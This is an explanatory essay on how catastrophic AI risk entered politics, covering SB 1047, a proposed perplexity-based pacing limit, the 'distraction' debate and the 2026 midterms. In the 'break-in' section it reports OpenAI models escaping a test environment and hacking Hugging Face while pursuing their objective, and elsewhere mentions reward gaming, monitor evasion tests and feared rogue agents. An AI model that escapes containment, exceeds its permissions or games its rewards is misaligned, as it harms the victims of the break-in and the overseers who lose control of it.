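The assumption that nobody can stop AI mattered most for catastrophic risk. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he told the same hearing that he didn't expect a pause, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Russell and Bengio, two of the three witnesses that day, had signed the letter asking for a pause. If the speed of development is not up for decision, legislators can only discuss how to manage the results.

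But Leach makes the senators sound more passive than they were. She quotes representative passages and doesn't count how often anyone disagreed. At the first hearing, Altman asked for a government agency to license powerful models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing system of their own. Congress passed no such system, but two senators from opposing parties had been willing to let the government refuse to license a model. A licensing body would still have needed experts to tell it which models were safe.

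### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best counter-example to the idea that catastrophic risk stayed with the experts. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in 2024 to regulate models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

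*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared this with Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included protection from discrimination in safety. A model could be safe under one document and unsafe under the other. Wang argues that groups with different aims can work together on "safety" without agreeing on a definition, and that the vagueness hides a political choice about whom to protect. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, had raised a similar objection at the time of the Bletchley summit.

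The fight over the bill was loud and extended well beyond specialists. OpenAI, Google, Meta and technology investors opposed it. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the Hollywood actors' union, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the technology. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, publicly opposed the bill even though it came from her own party in her own state. The legislature passed it anyway, but Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it in September 2024.

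This counts against the prediction that catastrophic risks attract little political conflict until an accident hurts someone. Nobody had been hurt, yet the issue gained attention, new participants and bitter opponents. It did not divide the parties, since Democrats led both sides. A proposal that would have cost particular companies money triggered the conflict, which fits what Jacobson and colleagues found about stronger policy tools.

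Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then sent the question back to specialists, asking a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Their report appeared in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

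### A limit on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a new kind of threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm:

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and with a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

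Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of OpenAI's figures for the logarithm. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. The score can therefore show that a model is entering unfamiliar territory, but not what the danger is.

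The proposal does fix one fault of the computing thresholds. A company that trained a better model with fewer operations would stay under a computing threshold, but the model's perplexity would still fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

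Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the score. The figures that IT之家 reports from his reply show the problem:

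| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended.

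Companies could cheat, too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them to advance quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit because they think a slowdown is already urgent and a flawed standard can be improved.

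Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. He also wants to track how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports the share of that research done by AI, along with figures on oversight and computing power. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this share and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

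Better measures would not settle who decides when monitoring is good enough. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to judge, with auditors who can read the training code and data. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". Under a voluntary agreement between developers, voters would have no say in those choices unless a legislature took them over.

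## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Some critics think that experts' warnings of catastrophes such as human extinction divert attention, money and law from people whom AI has already hurt through biased software, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs. If they are right, a danger that has no victims yet has taken priority over harms with known victims, which is roughly the opposite of what the claim about visibility predicts.

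### Who makes the charge

The charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said stories about superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) were important but could distract from pressing problems. The charge spread in 2023, after the open letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. That June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

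Kamala Harris made a milder version of the complaint on 1 November 2023, the day before she was due at the Bletchley summit. She wanted to widen the definition of safety without reducing attention to catastrophe. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition. In the same speech, she called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats that demanded global action, and announced the American AI Safety Institute.

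AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, goes further. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter but object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. To take invented numbers, suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and humanity would otherwise have a trillion descendants. The expected gain is 10^-6 × 10^12, or a million lives, so a longtermist would choose the project over a law certain to save 10,000 people today. Loi and colleagues reply that nobody can know the one-in-a-million figure, and that human rights don't belong in such a calculation. This is a fair objection to longtermists, but someone can also worry about extinction purely for the sake of the eight billion people already alive.

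Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the newest version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They call the fear of AI a moral panic that the heads of AI companies encourage, because a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful and therefore valuable. They think this panic paralyses efforts to deal with real harms. Yet some governments have acted on a present harm while warnings of catastrophe were prominent. The same paper reports that New York State, Thailand and several cities have temporarily halted the building of data centres, partly because of the strain on land and energy.

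"Distraction" can mean that individuals worry less about present harms, that institutions such as legislatures and newspapers spend less time on them, or that funders give less money to people working on them. One can happen without the others. For example, voters may care about biased lending as much as before while the committee that would have dealt with it spends the year on bioweapons.

### What the headlines did to readers

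It is easiest to test whether warnings of catastrophe distract individuals. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. To keep the tone consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. One group read five headlines about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

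Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, those who read about existential risks should have rated immediate harms lower.

| Effect of reading about existential risks on | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
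|---|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Perceived impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they also calculated stricter p-values that allow for this. By the stricter standard, only the two results in the top row and the February result in the second row are significant. The headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms.

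The −0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the charge. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the effect did not reappear in June. Half of the participants in May were British and none were in June, so the June study can't rule out an effect on British readers.

A bigger limitation is that ratings don't force anyone to choose between risks. Someone can give both extinction and bias a 10, but newspapers have limited space and committees have limited time. The earlier studies also included rankings and a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. The researchers also chose what people read, so the studies don't test the part of the charge that concerns what editors decide to print. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that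 discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence against the simple claim that warnings distract individuals, and leaves open the questions about agendas, funding and regulators.

### The argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote the charge as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Anyone who rejects the conclusion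 has to reject one of these premises.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in the politics of many industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their industries. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that AI companies steer debate towards the future, and note that Google's chief executive publicly called Gemini's historical pictures unacceptable. As for laws, Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

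They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger of AI may increase attention to the others. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* had argued the opposite, that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Both claims could be true. If attention is finite, talk of extinction must draw it away from something, but that could be a subject unrelated to AI.

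The analysis is weakest on the executives. They may not have needed talk of extinction to get invited to the Senate, but it could still have given them a more comfortable subject to discuss there. Loi and colleagues explain why it might be comfortable. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. But this fits badly with the industry's opposition to SB 1047, since a law based on a warning can cost a company a lot even if the warning itself costs nothing.

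Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible where the remedies differ. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent loss of control. One of these colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for a pause, so he is not neutral in the dispute.

### Did institutions change the subject?

The critics' best evidence is about institutions. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers related to catastrophe, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing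 international and national processes suited the other harms better. This division is reasonable if those processes actually address those harms.

Bias also received less attention at several expert bodies after 2023, but fear of extinction was often not the obvious cause. When the American and British institutes narrowed their work, officials talked about security. The EU code of practice is better evidence for the critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms, because it demoted discrimination but not loss of control.

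In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many speculative calculations of when disaster would come, but almost nothing about the chips, money and politics on which any AI future depends. They argue that because attention is limited, resources devoted to one future are inevitably taken from another future or from a present problem, but they don't measure this effect. Their review also can't show whether other researchers stopped studying bias, because they selected papers that were mainly about existential risk.

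It is easy to picture the dispute as a contest between two camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, add a third and compare one text from each:

| Camp | Text | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* | A worldwide halt to advanced AI, or strict limits on it |
| Accelerationist | Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Faster development, with little regulation |
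| Critical | The Distributed AI Research Institute's research philosophy | Technology that serves marginalised communities, and the freedom to refuse harmful systems |

One text is a small sample of accelerationist thought, but accelerationists offer another explanation for why laws on present harms fail. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he removed both its provisions on discrimination and its reporting rule for the largest models. Bareis and colleagues blur the difference between accelerationists and people who warn of existential risk. They write that Andreessen's ties to Vice-President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although Andreessen's manifesto treats such caution as an enemy.

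*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of what American institutions write about. It uses a language model's classification of 684 federal documents on AI, proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 22.0% |
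| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 19.4% |

Dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination, but the documents that mention discrimination are more likely to include detailed measures. Environmental harm and damage to jobs look neglected, but concern about loss of control is unlikely to be the reason, since AI pursuing its own goals appears in about as few documents. Ordinary computer security gets far more attention than any of these. The counts combine all six years, so they can't show whether attention to one subject reduced attention to another.

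To settle the question, researchers would need to know how much time particular institutions spent on each harm before and after the spring of 2023. They should count both the hours and their share of the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a committee holds 10 hearings on AI one year, 6 of them on present harms, and 30 the next year, 12 of them on present harms. The number of hearings on present harms doubles, but their share falls from 60% to 40%.

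Even the doubling wouldn't prove that nothing was lost, because ChatGPT made every AI issue more prominent. A comparison with a similar committee that heard few warnings of catastrophe would help:

$$D = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

A is the number of hearings on present harms in the committee that heard the warnings, B is the number in the other committee, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If A rises by 6, from 6 to 12, and B rises by 9, from 6 to 15, D is −3, so the warnings may have led to three fewer hearings on present harms. A committee that did not hear the warnings would be hard to find, since the warnings of 2023 were front-page news. State legislatures might differ enough in how often catastrophic risk came up to allow a comparison, and dated documents like those Hung and colleagues used could supply part of the record.

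### The money

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good), has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, so it excludes later funding. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI advertised fewer research jobs on effects on society than on speculative dangers in August 2025, though they didn't publish a count. Their most specific example of influence is a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

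The fellowship shows that the funder had access, but not that Heinrich neglected other harms as a result. The $336 million is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a funder that ranks causes by expected value might have spent it on something unrelated to AI instead. To show that funders were distracted, critics would have to find money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

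Some funding for work on present harms grew after the warnings. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Harris announced in her London speech that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to aims such as protecting workers and preventing discrimination. This makes a general collapse in funding unlikely, at least at first. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so a slower shift could have come later.

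### The opposite charge

Some philosophers make the reverse complaint, that emphasising present harms makes catastrophic risk look unserious. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticises the *Nature* editorial for calling warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives". He holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

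Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold would damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that even this rate is only a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI, because eight billion lives are at stake.

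An obvious objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Loi and colleagues don't trust such estimates because they are personal judgements about something that has never happened. This disagreement matters more than the one about distraction, because someone who believes the 5% figure will think catastrophic risk gets too little attention even if it takes some from bias, while someone who thinks the figure is meaningless will object to any time spent on that risk.

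Price shows that an influential journal was dismissive of existential risk, but not that its readers became dismissive too. Hoes and Gilardi's study could help test the effect on readers, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks. Their article concentrates on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, but their data are public, so anyone can check whether that group took existential risk less seriously.

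Price thinks people should care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. AlgorithmWatch describes one way this could happen, in which violations of rights weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against larger threats. If so, legislators who work on disinformation are also doing a little to reduce the risk of extinction. How much is unclear, because the 2022 paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

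## How catastrophic risk entered party politics in 2026

In the second half of 2026, American politicians argued about catastrophic risk and present harms in the same election campaign. By then the parties had split over bias, but not over AI as a whole. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, November 2025) described worries about unchecked AI as widespread and not tied to one party.

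### Campaign groups before the crisis

The groups that fought over AI in 2026 were organising well before that summer. In October 2025 Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, announced they were running for the House of Representatives as Democrats. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. He raised $1.2 million on his first day. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* suggested that this was partly because many supporters of AI safety are rich.

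Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so the dispute at first divided the industry more than the parties.

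Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The debate over catastrophic risk had already drawn new participants and bitter opponents, but in this race they were competing only for Democratic votes.

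### A break-in and a resignation

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible (Fortune, 2026). The models had left a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing the objective OpenAI had given them. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Gokmen, 2026). It later brought in METR and another research group to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

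The break-in had a named victim, but it was a company, and the event was far from a catastrophe. It made the issue more prominent and drew in security firms, outside evaluators and rival executives who wanted more details, but it didn't immediately divide the parties. In mid-September, The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* still described polarisation over AI as only just beginning.

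Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He warned that AI could "kill us all" before the end of the decade, said colleagues shared this fear, and repeated the warning on prime-time television. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI in line with human aims, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. In the same week, Anthropic announced it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons.

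The resignation drew senior politicians into the debate within days. On 10 September Barack Obama urged Democrats to prepare "a framework for a very public conversation" about AI. The next day Hillary Clinton said the technology was becoming too dangerous for partisanship to paralyse Washington. By then Democrats were loudly demanding new regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Reporters could tell Coxon's story, as they had told the families' stories in the chatbot lawsuits, but he had witnessed a danger without being harmed by it.

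Over the weekend of 12–13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow the improvement of its models through voluntary cooperation and government regulation. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that Sam Altman agreed and put off OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027 over safety concerns, and that Elon Musk made a similar call. Nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies supported the idea.

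Amodei and Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which contained no specific request to governments. The later call for a slowdown gave politicians a definite proposal to oppose, since a slowdown would cost money and might help China. The call also drew more attention to the issue and brought company staff into the debate, but the executives who made it had no party in common.

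### Trump's reply

President Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said it pleased only China. In another post, quoted in the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*, he blamed the "AI Hoax" on "Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared it to their "Global Warming Scam".

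These posts probably did more than any earlier step to divide the parties. They were an elite cue, a signal that supporters take from a party leader or other trusted figure about what to think of an issue. Many Republicans had no settled view on whether humans could lose control of AI, but they had one on climate change, and Trump told them that the two were the same kind of lie. He also grouped people who feared extinction with people who didn't want a data centre nearby. His claims didn't fit the facts well, because the loudest warnings had come from company executives, including Musk, a huge donor to Republicans.

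Leading Republicans took different positions on regulating AI. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, warned that hasty regulation would make America lose the AI race with China, and wanted AI companies to "self-police". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that found their own models frightening to slow down without asking permission. He suspected them of wanting a cartel and protection from lawsuits. Vice-President JD Vance said on 15 September that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop, but called the industry's pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was negotiating a safety bill with Democrats.

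The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action. But on the day of Trump's posts, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to rebuild the party's ties with the technology industry. Hindustan Times notes that the project's funder, the investor Ron Conway, had also supported Leading the Future.

On 15 September the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington meeting of people alarmed by AI, gave a platform to both Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter. Both called for urgent laws to slow the technology and attacked the power of tech "oligarchs". The assembly drew more attention to the issue and brought in activists who would never have read a company's safety framework, but it cut across the party division that Trump had just encouraged. The American Conservative expected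 an "AI-maximalist" Republican Party and a sceptical Democratic one by 2028, but noted that Bannon, Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis were still resisting this on the right.

### Competing bills

The bills in Congress were less partisan than the speeches.

| Sponsors or negotiators | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on "superintelligent" AI |
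| Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Independent government auditors inside AI companies, and a federal "kill switch" for emergencies |
| Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Reportedly, a power for the government to ask a court to block a model's release |
| Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory government testing of models |

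Three of the four bills had support from both parties, so Congress was divided mostly over how much power the government should have. Johnson could still block a House vote on any of them, and Congress had passed none by the election. The bills involved legislators in decisions they had mostly left to companies and testing institutes.

One House proposal would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent "catastrophic" risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. That threshold is much lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 framework. Unlike OpenAI's safety staff, a legislator who sets the threshold too high can also be voted out.

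Legislators also disagreed about whether AI bills should cover present harms. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, expected that supporters of regulation would have to compromise on this to win votes from both parties. A bill that covered only biological weapons might offend few people. Adding liability and children's use of chatbots would give more voters a reason to care about the bill, but more companies would also have reason to oppose it.

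### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a one-page voluntary accord on it with the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the accord's four layers. Each company will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team will check that these controls work, an external auditor will assess them independently, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

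Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, wanted Congress to do so at once, with mandatory testing and incident reporting. Amodei signed the accord but said how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

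This depoliticising agreement handed decisions to auditors and board committees, as governments had handed interest rates to central banks, but it was made with as much publicity as possible. Trump then took reporters' questions for about 30 minutes with the executives lined up behind him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that one reporter asked whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans in November. The event therefore drew more attention to the issue but brought in few new participants. Trump could hardly go on treating the whole danger as imaginary after signing a document about how to control it, so the parties increasingly disagreed about whether the controls should be compulsory.

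### What the campaign money bought

The two networks spent well over $100 million on the midterms. The figures below, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, make the side that wanted light regulation look more successful.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
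| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 (two races uncalled) | 10 of 17 |

A network can get a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and Leading the Future backed many in safe seats. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Both networks had spent most heavily in the primaries, $50.7 million in total, including $21.3 million on Bores's race.

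That race also hurt the winning side. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future and a linked group then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

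Much of the advertising also revealed little about the groups' real interest. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The same network paid for one praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting "back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another praising Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads exploit party division without adding to the public argument about AI. The spending doesn't reliably buy candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

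Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in 2026, so the fight was not simply between the industry and its critics. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but Public First's donors helped elect two legislators who know the subject. Wiener, who had legislated on catastrophic risk, and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, both won House seats.

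### A major factor for 56% of voters

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats unassigned. Elnashar's *Incoming Democratic majorities put AI giants on notice* reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The day after the election, Hashim judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

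Both can be right, because voters could call as many things a major factor as they liked, and roughly nine in ten said so of government corruption and the cost of living. For example, if 56 of 100 voters call AI a major factor, but 30 of those 56 would have voted Democratic anyway because of prices or Trump and 23 would have voted Republican anyway, AI changed at most three votes. This split is invented, and the same 56% could also include 20 changed votes. When pollsters make people choose a single issue, very few choose AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres.

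The size of the Democratic victory makes the effect harder to isolate. Trump's approval was 38% in early results from CBS News, and most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and the war with Iran was a mistake. Those grievances helped Democrats everywhere, whatever their position on AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) points out that candidates who attacked data centres won Senate races in Ohio and South Carolina, but Adam Hamilton also won in Kansas on a moderate, religious platform.

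A researcher would have to compare the gains of Democrats who campaigned on AI with those of similar Democrats who didn't. But the two groups probably differed, because candidates campaigned on AI where data centres were already unpopular. Greg Abbott's defeat in Texas is also hard to interpret. The Republican governor had courted data centres, then froze new connections to the grid in August. Voters may have punished him for the earlier policy, or barely noticed either one.

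Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that survey respondents who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is better evidence that the backlash helped Democrats than a list of winners. But some people may have turned against data centres because Trump liked them, in which case dislike of Trump explains both the opinion and the vote.

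### The data-centre votes

Local ballot measures are clearer evidence of opposition to data centres, because people could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Voters took the side opposed to the industry in 40 of 41. This evidence is weaker than the total suggests, since 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, some only required approval or changed zoning rules, and the count includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Still, a partisan wave would not easily explain such a lopsided result. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area, even though they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

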